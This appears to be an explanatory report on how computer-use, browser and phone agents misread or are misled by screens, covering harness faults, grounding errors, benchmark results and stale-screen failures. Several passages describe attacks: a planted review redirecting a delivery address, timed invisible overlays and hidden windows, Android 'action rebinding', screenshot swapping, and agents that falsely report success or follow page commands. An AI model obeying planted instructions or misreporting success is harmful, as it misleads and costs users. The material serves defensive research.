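# How AI agents misread, or are misled by, the screens, web pages and sensors they act on

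## How an agent observes the world and where the observation can fail

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent operates websites using the page's structure, a picture of the page, or both. People use these agents to fill in forms, shop and update customer records. Related systems steer cars and robots using cameras and other sensors. All of these systems act on an indirect reading of the things they change, and that reading can be wrong.

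Suppose a user asks a browser agent to order a replacement water filter for less than $30. A program called the harness connects the model to the browser. It takes a screenshot of the shop's page and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a click on the search box. The harness performs the click and sends a new screenshot. This loop repeats as the model types the product name, opens a result, puts the filter in the basket, checks the address and presses "Place order". It ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of another action.

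Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the same loop. The model never connects directly to the computer. The developer's application receives each request, turns it into a mouse or keyboard event and returns the result. The model may also send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter. This saves time, but the model chooses the later actions before seeing what the earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that if the first click misses, the rest of the batch runs on stale assumptions.

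### State and observation

The state is how the environment actually is at a given moment, including what no screenshot or sensor shows. For the filter order it covers the pixels on the screen, but also the stock count on the shop's server and whether the user's login is still valid. The observation is what the agent receives about the state. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write the relation as

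o = O(s)

where s is the state, o the observation, and O whatever process turns one into the other. For a screenshot, O is the drawing of the page and the capture of its pixels. For a physical sensor, O also adds noise. The agent picks an action from o and the user's goal, the action changes s, and the loop starts again.

O discards information, so two different states can give the same observation. For example, the shop's server may have logged the user out a minute ago while the checkout page on the screen looks exactly as it did before. An agent that relies only on the current screenshot must behave the same way whether or not the user is still logged in. If the right actions differ, it will be wrong in one of the two cases, no matter how well it reads the screenshot or reasons about it.

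A screen that is ambiguous by itself may be clear to an agent with a record of what it clicked two steps ago. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's next action as a probability that depends on the current observation, the earlier observations and actions, and the instruction. The agent can also get more information by scrolling, reloading the basket or holding the pointer over a chart.

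*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a staged change to a test checkout page that neither a person nor a pixel comparison would have detected. The researchers switched on a fully transparent layer one second after the agent took its screenshot. The page had changed, but images from before and after were identical, pixel for pixel.

Real software also hides information from agents without any such staging. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes computer use as control under partial observation, in which windows change at times the agent doesn't control, permission prompts appear after the agent has formed its plan, and the agent learns some facts about a tool only after using it.

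### What the agent receives

Screenshots are the most general kind of observation. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in its main tests because every desktop, phone and website can supply them, whereas not every application exposes clean data about its buttons and fields. A screenshot leaves out anything not displayed at that moment, such as the lower part of a long page or a value that appears only when the pointer rests on a bar in a chart. Some menus are missing even while they are open. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. The browser drew the list of options outside the page, so it never appeared in the agent's screenshots.

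Shrinking the screenshot loses more detail. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution display becomes about 5 pixels wide when the harness reduces the image to 1280 by 720.

The DOM is the browser's internal tree of page elements, including elements that are not visible on screen. It gives exact text, so the agent doesn't have to recognise letters in an image, but it is enormous on most modern sites, which is why *Building Browser Agents* (2025) considers the raw version impractical. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from the DOM can read content that is hidden or off-screen for a human visitor. The DOM may also lack information that a person can see. Han found sites that store digits as obscure characters which only the site's own font displays as numbers. On one site, these characters made up 3.5% of a line, and they were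 the value the agent needed.

The accessibility tree is a list of interface elements with names and roles, made for screen readers and also used by agents. In *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, a typical entry has a role ("checkbox"), a name ("Toggle Todo") and a short reference that the agent can use to act on the element. This format is compact and easy for a language model to handle. But according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the tree often has nothing useful about content drawn as a picture, embedded video, or frames from another site.

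An agent that identifies screen elements by their labels depends on developers to supply them, and many do not. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a label. Some of the unlabelled elements are probably decorative, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Still, the fields where an agent must enter data are the least likely to be labelled. Existing labels can also be wrong or out of date, as *Tactile* (2026) reports of its own agent's inputs.

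Many designs therefore combine an accessibility tree with a screenshot, so the harness can check one against the other. The agent's view still differs from a person's, however. The tree can contain text that the visible interface lacks, and a screenshot preserves very faint text that most people would overlook. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) treats both mismatches as opportunities for an attacker.

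Vehicles and robots use other kinds of input, such as cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. A camera records a grid of colours and brightness, and software has to infer distance from it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 60 metres in 200 nanoseconds, so an echo after that time means an object is about 30 metres away. Lidar measures shape and distance well but cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, and glass may return almost no signal. A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of radio signals. It gives coordinates but does not detect what is in the road, and signals that bounce off tall buildings can shift those coordinates by many metres.

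### Clicking a point or naming an element

After an agent decides to press "Place order", it must find the right element or the right spot on the screen. Researchers call this step grounding, and there are two common ways to do it.

The agent can specify where to click by giving coordinates, such as 640 pixels across and 410 down. This works on anything visible, including pictures and remote desktops, but the coordinates must match the screen's scale. In Han's first full run, the model's provider shrank each screenshot from 1920 by 1080 pixels to roughly 1440 by 810 before the model received it. The harness did not correct for this, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner, even though the model had located its targets to within a few pixels. After Han fixed the conversion, along with some other faults, the agent's score on 24 test tasks rose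 from 8 successes to 20.

An agent can also identify an element by its reference in the accessibility tree or the DOM. The reference still points to the same button if the layout changes and the button moves. If the page has changed and the reference is no longer valid, Playwright returns an error and suggests a new snapshot, whereas a click on coordinates lands on whatever is there without an error. But a reference can stay valid when the meaning of an action changes. For example, the "Place order" button can keep its reference while the price beside it goes up.

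Some agents skip the interface for much of their work and write code or edit files directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort this way on the benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It did well where files and services had a clear structure and less well where a constraint appeared only on the visible page.

### Seven ways an observation fails

The filter order can go wrong in most of the ways that matter:

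1. The agent misreads the screen. It takes the price of a single filter for the price of the two-pack, though both are in plain view.
2. The observation is out of date. The price rises during the observation-to-action gap, the time between capturing an observation and carrying out the action based on it.
3. The agent wrongly takes what it sees as proof of success. The button turns grey after the click, and the agent reports that the filter is on its way. The payment had failed.
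4. Someone has planted instructions. A customer review contains a sentence addressed to shopping assistants, with a different delivery address.
5. The page is deceptive without giving any orders. A box that starts out ticked turns a single purchase into a monthly subscription.
6. The agent is wrong about whether the system is real. It takes the shop for a test copy and places the order to see what happens.
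7. The reading is physically false. This one needs a machine with sensors: the van that delivers the filter gets a forged positioning signal and computes a location two streets away.

These kinds of failure overlap. An advertisement that slides under the pointer just before a click makes the observation out of date, and someone may have timed it deliberately. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A fresh screenshot corrects an out-of-date price, for example, but doesn't protect against a planted review.

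The planted review is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions placed in content and follows them as if the user had given them. This can happen because the user's request and the shop's text reach the model through the same input, so the model has to work out which instructions to follow. Under OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, only direct instructions from the user count as permission. Models don't always follow such rules. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

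Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It matters which of the two a figure refers to. In one test in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent had only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also had a screenshot, a difference well within chance. At the tree-only rate of about 9% per run, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at the same scenario would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. A low rate may also mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks, whether for its user or an attacker, rather than good at resisting attacks. With the tree alone, the same agent completed its ordinary task only 12.5% of the time.

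### How small errors add up

An agent that reads the screen correctly 98% of the time sounds dependable. Over a long task it isn't. If each reading is independent of the others, the probability that 50 in a row are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of such runs contain no misreading, and the other 64% contain at least one.

Agents are now tested on tasks that take far more than fifty steps. *OSWorld 2.0* consists of 108 office, creative and technical tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. If each call had a 98% chance of being correct, an agent would get through 318 calls without an error about once in 600 attempts. Each call would need to be 99.8% reliable for a 50% chance of an error-free run.

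Actual agents succeed much more often than once in 600. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Later models have scored higher. Steel.dev's leaderboard shows 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. Scores that count partial credit are far higher, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on the subset of tasks that work offline. These scores reflect more than misreading. The benchmark's makers found that agents mostly handled buttons and menus well, but failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check.

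Agents do better than multiplying their per-step success rates would predict, mainly because they recover from mistakes. Most mistakes on a computer can be repaired, as when an agent opens the wrong product page, notices, and goes back. If an agent repairs four out of five misreadings, its harmful error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and its chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Agents seem to have room to improve at this, since those in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

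The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. While it was present, Han's scaling fault spoiled every click in a run. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without errors than the multiplication predicts, and the remaining runs contain more errors.

Noticing a mistake does little good, however, after the agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a message or transferring money. If 5 of the 50 steps are irreversible, and the agent can still repair four-fifths of its misreadings on the other 45, the chance of a good run drops from 82% to about 75%. This calculation understates the damage because it counts a wrong transfer and a wrong search term equally as one failed run, even though the user can redo the search but may not get the money back. This is why Anthropic advises developers to have the agent stop and ask the user before it submits a form, buys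 something, sends a message or changes data.

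## Misreading a screen when nobody is attacking

An agent can click the wrong thing on a page that nobody has tampered with. Turning a screen into a click takes six steps. The harness captures the screen and scales the picture to a size the model accepts. The model recognises the buttons, fields and text, interprets what the screen as a whole shows, and chooses a target. The harness then converts that choice into a position on the real screen.

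An error at any step can cause the same misplaced click, but the fix depends on which step went wrong. A better model may recognise more buttons, though it can't correct a coordinate that the harness converts wrongly afterwards.

### Capturing the screen

A screenshot shows what is visible at each point, but not which window will receive a click there. UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent from ByteDance, failed to send a WhatsApp message for this reason. While working, it minimised its main window and kept a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. The status window did not cover the text field, so the agent could type the greeting, but it did cover the "Send" button. When the agent clicked where it saw the button, the operating system gave the click to the status window, and the message was never sent. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Understanding Tool-Mediated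 Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, for which they collected 335 such failures.

Taking a screenshot can also change the screen. In computer_use_ootb, another agent in the collection, the screenshot tool closed a dropdown menu before the agent could pick an option. The agent reopened the menu, took another screenshot, which closed it again, and repeated this indefinitely.

Sometimes the screen capture leaves out part of the page. The web agent SeeAct was looking for a table column named "topics", which a person could have reached by scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched, and stopped.

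### Scaling the picture

Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, has a tool that gives the model the screen size. According to Shao and colleagues, the tool reports 1920 × 1080 regardless of the display's actual size.

Suppose the real display is 2560 × 1440 and the agent wants a button at (2000, 1200), counting pixels from the top left corner. In a 1920 × 1080 frame, the same button is at

2000 × 1920/2560 = 1500

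1200 × 1080/1440 = 900

The model outputs (1500, 900), which is correct for the screen size it was given. If the harness passes those numbers straight to the mouse, the click lands 500 pixels too far left and 300 pixels too high. To hit the button, the harness has to undo the scaling by multiplying x by 2560/1920 and y by 1440/1080.

This is the same three-quarters error that spoiled Han's first full run. It is easy to miss in testing because it doesn't appear on a developer's 1920 × 1080 monitor. On the larger display, if a menu icon were at (40, 40), the agent would click at (30, 30), which is probably still on the icon. The error grows with distance from the top-left corner, and the agent can't reach about 44% of the screen because no click can land beyond 1920 across or 1080 down. A display with different proportions, such as 2560 × 1600, also needs a different correction for height than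 for width.

### Recognising elements and judging the whole screen

In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that agents made on public datasets of phone tasks. They counted an error as a hallucination only if human experts with the same information would have chosen better. By that standard, an agent isn't misreading the screen if it has no way to know that a shop has logged the user out.

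Asked to return to the previous screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, clicked a "back arrow" in the bottom left corner, where there was no arrow. It should have used the phone's own Back command. Other agents found a real control but misunderstood it. One agent, asked to adjust the tint with a slider, clicked the most prominent button nearby instead of dragging. An agent may also have to locate a control by its position relative to other elements. To choose 8 pm on a Sunday in a calendar grid, for example, it has to combine a row label with a column label.

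An agent can recognise every element and still misjudge the screen as a whole. Jin and colleagues show a PIN screen with three digits already entered, where the agent decided it still had to enter the third. Similar-looking screens may also need different actions. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maps app whose page for setting up directions resembles the page that shows the route.

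Sometimes the right command isn't visible until the agent opens a menu or uses a shortcut. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, call this hidden operation blindness. One of their agents had to create a bookmarks folder but pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.

### Hitting the target

Choi and colleagues count a miss as a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning names the right target and a suitable action but the click lands elsewhere. If the reasoning names the wrong button, the agent either misread the screen or planned badly.

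Small targets on large screens are much harder for agents to locate. Jin and colleagues tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating interfaces, on two grounding benchmarks. The model found the right element 86.6% of the time on ScreenSpot-V2, which mixes phone, desktop and web screens, but 43.8% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses specialised software at very high resolution.

The harness can also mishandle a well-chosen target. In UI-TARS-desktop, one component rounds coordinates in JavaScript and another in Python. JavaScript rounds 640.5 to 641, whereas Python rounds halves to the nearest even number and gives 640. One pixel rarely matters, except at the edge of a tiny control. The web agent LaVague made a more serious mistake when it rejected a usable element because something covered its centre, even though other clickable parts were exposed. The phone agent AppAgent, which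 picks elements by number, crashed when it tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements.

### How common each kind of error is

Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and had another language model label what went wrong. A task could get several labels:

- The agent misread the visible screen in 73.1% of tasks.
- It missed a hidden operation in 67.1%.
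- It aimed at the right target and missed in 27.5%.
- It planned badly, for example by following the wrong step or stopping too early, in 82.6%.

The agent had up to 50 steps per task, and a single mistake could be enough for a label, so these percentages are far higher than the chance of misreading any one screen.

On web pages, by contrast, clicks that missed their target affected 70.0% of 50 tasks from the WebForge benchmark, while hidden operations affected only 8.0%. The researchers attribute this to web pages showing most of their controls openly but packing many small ones close together. On a third benchmark, AgentNetBench, which checks one action at a time against recorded screenshots, misreading the screen was the most common error, at 45.1%.

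They also tested a popular remedy, showing the agent full screenshots from earlier runs of similar tasks. On OSWorld, this reduced misread screens from 73.1% to 69.6%, but raised missed clicks from 27.5% to 36.1% and missed hidden operations from 67.1% to 78.8%. The extra screenshots helped the agent orient itself but also distracted it. A more selective version worked better. It stored only the part of the screen that an action affected, retrieved only examples relevant to the current subtask, and added examples of how to recover from mistakes. Misread screens fell to 32.3% and missed clicks to 22.5%, while task success rose from 18.3% with no memory to 27.2%. Cropping the screenshots alone left misread screens at 68.3%.

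Zhang and colleagues ran eight agents on tasks from three phone apps and three websites to see where failures happen, grouping screens by purpose rather than appearance. On average, 20% of these groups accounted for 60.4% of the failures, although this share varied widely between agents and apps. The researchers then examined failures at the worst screens by hand. In 28.7% of them, the agent misjudged whether the task was finished. In 27.3%, it did not notice that the screen had changed, or wrongly assumed that nothing more was needed there. In another 18.2%, it carried out only some of the conditions in an instruction, and 11.2% came from unfamiliar controls such as filters.

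Failures cluster on certain screens, so extra guidance can be limited to those screens. When the researchers gave agents guidance only on screens where failures had been frequent, the share of correct steps rose by 2.8 percentage points. Giving the same kind of guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2 points. On runs not used to identify the problem screens, selective guidance raised the share by 1.9 points.

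Jin and colleagues measured how often three models hallucinated on deliberately error-prone queries. With Google's Gemini 3 as the judge, the rates ranged from 41.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counting errors of both reasoning and perception. The general-purpose Qwen model had more trouble with perception, especially with how elements relate to each other. The specialised UI-TARS model perceived screens better but more often ignored the instruction for the current step. The rates for all three models fell to between 21% and 25% after further training on about 9,000 examples, which taught them to describe the screen before deciding what to do.

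All these shares depend heavily on which judge does the labelling. For one model, GUI-Owl-7B, Gemini 3 labelled 54.5% of answers as containing hallucinations, while another judge labelled 39.0%. The studies also count different things, so there is no single figure for how much agent failure comes from misreading.

### Pop-ups and other everyday disturbances

Most tests start from a tidy screen. The common-corruptions benchmark, which Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, built from 369 OSWorld tasks, adds nine disturbances of the kind that people meet every day. None involves an attacker. The best existing agent in the test was UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

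| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed screen | 24.2% |
| Marks on the screen, as from a screensaver | 23.3% |
| Subtitles from a music or video app | 22.8% |
| Stray click on a menu or button | 22.5% |
| No network connection | 22.0% |
| Application minimised | 20.8% |
| Overlapping application windows | 19.3% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% |
| Request to verify a login | 10.5% |
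| Pop-up window | 10.3% |

Across the nine disturbances, the agent completed 18.1% of tasks on average, about a quarter fewer than on an undisturbed screen. (The published average of 18.74% includes the undisturbed run.) Three conditions caused most of the drop. Marks and subtitles, which change many pixels but leave the controls working, reduced completion very little.

In the recorded runs, the agent clicked on pop-ups even when they didn't cover the button it needed. After a stray click opened a menu, it turned to the menu and abandoned the file it had been creating. When a window closed for an unrelated reason, it assumed its own last action had closed it. It also kept trying to work when it had no network connection or when the screen asked for a password it didn't have.

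Sun and colleagues retrained the agent on disturbed screens and added a second model to describe each change and check the starting conditions. The success rate with pop-ups doubled to 21.5%. With login checks it rose to 20.2%, though part of that gain may come from the second model's ability to request a fresh start when the starting conditions are wrong. With changed resolution, it rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

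### What stronger models have improved

The models tested in that benchmark are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 4.2% of the benchmark's undisturbed tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70.2% of OSWorld tasks on average. The comparison is rough because the older test allowed at most 15 steps per task, but much of the difference must come from better models. Finding and pressing ordinary controls has probably improved most, which fits the results from *OSWorld 2.0*.

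Appearance can still affect newer models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each task three times, then replaced two of the runs with runs on screens that differed only cosmetically. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Vague instructions were a bigger problem for GPT-5. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed all three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%, about as much as it had fallen after the cosmetic changes. So some runs that look like misreadings may be reasonable guesses about what the user wanted.

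### Faults in the software around the model

When the status window covers the "Send" button, a stronger model may notice that the message is still unsent and press Enter instead of clicking again. But the button remains covered, and the next task may have no similar workaround.

Shao and colleagues studied faults of this kind in the tools that capture the screen, carry out actions and report back. They collected about 2,000 problem reports from users and developers of 40 open-source applications (16 for the web, 17 for desktops and 7 for phones). Filtering by keyword, by language model and by hand left 208 candidates, half closed and half still open.

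For closed reports, the researchers looked for evidence that the developers had acknowledged or fixed the fault. For open ones, they tried to reproduce the fault, using 62 tasks they wrote from the reports. They ran each task 20 times and recorded the screen, the agent's tool calls and the results. This confirmed 99 faults. They then searched the other 39 applications for each of these mistakes and counted every case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335.

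More than two-thirds of the collection therefore comes from looking for known mistakes in new places. This is good evidence that the mistakes are widespread, and 90% of the applications had at least two types of mistake, but it doesn't show how often a user would run into them. Commercial agents, whose code the researchers couldn't inspect, may differ.

Of the 335 failures, 88 arose while the software was observing the screen or locating a target. They follow three patterns, and the averages in the study imply roughly how many cases each has:

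- **Observation hallucination** (13 applications, about 35 cases). The software accepts something without checking that it exists, like AppAgent's element 70. This group also includes false reports of success.
- **Target grounding error** (15 applications, about 39 cases). The software ties the right target to the wrong place or rejects a usable one, as LaVague did.
- **State exposure gap** (7 applications, about 14 cases). The software leaves out something that affects the next action, such as the window on top or the real size of the display.

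The other 247 failures came later, in planning, carrying out actions and reporting their effects. Some involved timing, as when a tool reported success before the screen had finished updating.

Across all four stages, about 290 of the failures (86.6%) produced incorrect results. In 119 cases, the software behaved wrongly without a crash or any other signal that would have stopped it. AppAgent's crash made the problem visible, but an unsent message or a click in the wrong window may go unnoticed until a person checks.

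Many of the observation faults have simple fixes. The harness can read the display's actual size each time it takes a screenshot, and query the operating system for the topmost window at the target point before it clicks. It can move its own status window out of the way. If something covers the centre of a button, it can try clicking another part.

Shao and colleagues built MalvaGuard, a program that finds places where such checks are missing by reading an agent's source code without running it. It looks for code that observes the screen, calls the model or performs an action, then searches nearby for the check that should go with it. In 20 further applications, it found 86 of the 112 known faults (76.8%). It reported 150 faults in total, so its precision was 57.3%.

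MalvaGuard found every known case of some faults whose missing check belongs right beside the action, such as commands in the wrong format. It did less well on target grounding errors, because the code that captures the screen, scales the image and clicks is often spread across different files. For those errors, developers still need to run the agent on displays of different sizes and compare where it meant to click with where the click landed.

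## Acting on a screen that has since changed

An agent can read a screen correctly, choose the right button and aim accurately, but still press the wrong thing if the screen changes while the model is processing it. Security researchers call this kind of fault TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). A program checks something, then uses it as if it were the same after it has changed.

### From file names to buttons

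The problem is much older than AI agents. Suppose a program with administrator rights opens files for ordinary users. It checks that the user may read a file, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one that only the administrator may read. The check was correct when the program made it, but the name now leads to the restricted file, so the program opens that instead.

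Jiang and colleagues describe two standard repairs. The program can open the file once at the start and do everything through that connection, which stays attached to the same file even if someone changes what the name points to. Or the operating system can combine the check and the use into a single "atomic" step, which leaves no time for a change in between.

An agent that clicks on coordinates has neither protection. It checks the page by taking a screenshot and uses the result when it clicks, usually several seconds later. By then the coordinates, like a file name, may point to something else. Browsers also have no general command for an outside program to pause a page while a model generates its next action.

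Agents that work on files and records through tools can also act on something that has changed since they checked it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks for testing such agents. When the benchmark's makers combined rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes and fusing tools, the share of runs with this flaw fell only from 12% to 8%.

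### The same click, a different target

Jiang and colleagues define the fault by two conditions that must both hold:

s_c ≠ s_u

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state when the agent checks, s_u is the state when it acts, and a is the action. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to in state s. If only the clock in the corner of the screen has changed, s_c and s_u differ, but the action still refers to the same element, so the click is safe. If a banner has pushed "Place order" down the page, the target has changed too, because a click at the old coordinates refers to the button in s_c and to the banner in s_u.

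The researchers found an example on the Forbes home page. After the page loads, an agent picks a spot to click to continue reading. A moment later, the site loads an advertisement that partly covers that spot. The click lands on the advertisement and takes the agent to another page. Nobody was attacking the agent, and a person would probably have seen the advertisement appear and avoided it.

Their benchmark, DynWeb, covers three kinds of change:

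- **Layout.** A pop-up covers a link, a carousel rotates to the next product, or a late-loading advertisement takes the place of the item the agent wanted.
- **Data.** The button stays where it was, but the price, bid or stock count beside it changes. In one test, a ticket goes from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit has decided to buy.
- **Expiry.** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) runs out before the agent submits it. An agent that retries at the same speed can fail indefinitely.

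An expired code fits the definition only loosely. The agent still types the same digits into the same field, but the server no longer accepts them.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. Seven agents acted on an outdated screen in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) avoided this mistake in the five cases where the layout changed, but made it in the remaining nine. These three specify which page element to click instead of giving coordinates, which protects them from a moved button but not from a changed price. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks on coordinates and did no better than agents that use only screenshots.

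The results show that agents rarely catch such changes by themselves, but they don't measure how often the changes happen. On the purpose-built pages, the researchers timed each change to happen while the agent was planning. Some of the real cases are also harsh. In two, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, which moves every few seconds, so even a careful person would often give a slightly outdated number.

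### Information from an earlier page

Sometimes an agent relies on information it last checked many steps earlier, on a page it has since left. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this with a simulated clinic that changed an appointment's location after the agent had opened the page listing the appointment.

Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation step showed nothing extra. A reminder to verify the details, with a link to the original record, raised this to 2 of 16. When the confirmation step also showed the current location, Opus 5 booked correctly in 15 of 16. In all three conditions, the agent could reopen the record at any time.

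In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim, and the reimbursement limit changed after it had seen the policy. Opus 5 rechecked the policy unprompted and approved the right amount 10 times out of 10. Displaying the current policy again at the approval step raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 1 of 10 to 9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 0 to 5. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no comparable wording, which may be why Opus 5 rechecked only in the insurance task. The samples are small, but a jump from 2 to 15 out of 16 is very unlikely to be chance.

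### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds between capturing a screenshot and carrying out the resulting action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, over ten OSWorld tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps on phones, with averages of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across five Android agents, depending on the agent and the task. The model's computation and network travel take up most of that time.

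The delay between an agent's observation and its action can be longer than the model's response time. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a set of games that keep running while an agent decides what to do. The paper distinguishes response latency, the time from the observation to the model's reply, from action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. Action age is longer than response latency if the reply has to wait until the game next accepts a move.

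There can also be a delay between taking a screenshot and the model seeing it. The phone agent AppAgent saves each screenshot to shared storage, then copies it for the model to read. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) puts the time between those steps at 50 to 500 milliseconds. A malicious app with access to that storage can replace the screenshot during the delay, and the agent then plans from a screen the phone never displayed.

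To see what a gap of 6.51 seconds means in practice, suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, once every 30 seconds on average. The probability of at least one during a gap of Δ seconds is

1 − e^(−Δ/30)

and for the mean desktop gap this gives

1 − e^(−6.51/30) ≈ 0.20

So about one click in five would rest on information that had changed. Over ten such clicks, the chance that at least one would do so is about 89%. The rate of one change every 30 seconds is only an assumption. It might suit a live auction, but a settings window can stay the same for hours.

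### Changes timed by an attacker

An attacker doesn't have to rely on chance. The desktop study tried three kinds of interference, each triggered one second after the screenshot. The table shows the attack success rate as a share of 45 attempts per model:

| Interference | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
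| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Smaller notifications were less effective. None of Claude's clicks landed on a banner in the corner or a dialog in the middle of the screen, although the dialog usually stopped Claude from finishing the task.

Qwen's 0% in the second row comes from where it clicked, not from resistance to the attack. The hidden window appeared exactly where Claude clicks to press "Place Order". Qwen aimed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge, and GPT-4o aimed about 50 pixels lower than Claude, so some or all of their clicks missed the window. An attacker who knew which model was running could move the window to match. The invisible layer, from the test checkout page described earlier, covered the whole page, so it worked wherever the model aimed.

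All three methods assume that the attacker already runs code on the user's machine, for example through a malicious application or a browser extension. This is a strong assumption, because such a program can often read the user's files or send keystrokes without an agent. The success rates show that agents don't notice the switch, but they are little help in judging how much danger the agent adds.

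The danger is clearer on Android, which keeps apps apart. A notes app cannot press a button in a shopping app, but an agent that operates the phone can press buttons in both. Qian and colleagues first describe an accident in which a call comes in just as an agent is about to send a message, and the tap meant for "Send" answers the call. Their attack, action rebinding, causes the same error deliberately. A malicious app shows an ordinary screen with a button at a chosen point. While the model is processing that screen, the malicious app opens another app with a sensitive button at the same point, so the agent's tap lands on that button instead. Android lets apps open one another, and the malicious app does not itself need permission to send texts, take photos or spend money.

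The researchers tried this attack on six open-source agents and 15 tasks, including sending a text, installing an app and buying something. It succeeded in 80 of the 88 combinations of agent and task that the agents supported. Longer attacks exploited how agents recover from unexpected screens. An agent that finds itself in the wrong app often goes back to the previous one and tries again, which lets the malicious app set up the next tap.

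Confirmation prompts helped much less when they fit the previous screen. Agents approved a prompt to delete files in 1 of 60 trials when it followed an unrelated screen, but in 34 of 60 when the previous screen had said that the cache was full and needed clearing. Some agents pause before acting as a safety measure, which gives the attacker more time.

The attack works only if the user has installed the malicious app and asked the agent to use it. The attacker also needs to know roughly how fast the agent is and where the target button appears on that type of phone. The researchers also chose target apps that keep their place when the user switches away.

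### Four events and four failures

A faster model would shorten the gap, but it wouldn't prevent every failure of this kind. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide each step into four events:

- **Change (E).** Something relevant to the task changes.
- **Observation (O).** A new observation reaches the software that controls the agent.
- **Decision (D).** The action becomes final, and the agent can no longer alter it.
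- **Receipt (A).** The application receives the action.

An action can fail in four ways when the screen changes. In a missed failure, the evidence disappears before the agent observes it. In a stale failure, the agent decides using an older observation even though a newer one is available. In an invalidated failure, the action is right when the agent chooses it but wrong by the time the application receives it. In a late failure, the opportunity closes before the action arrives. All four can happen with the same response time.

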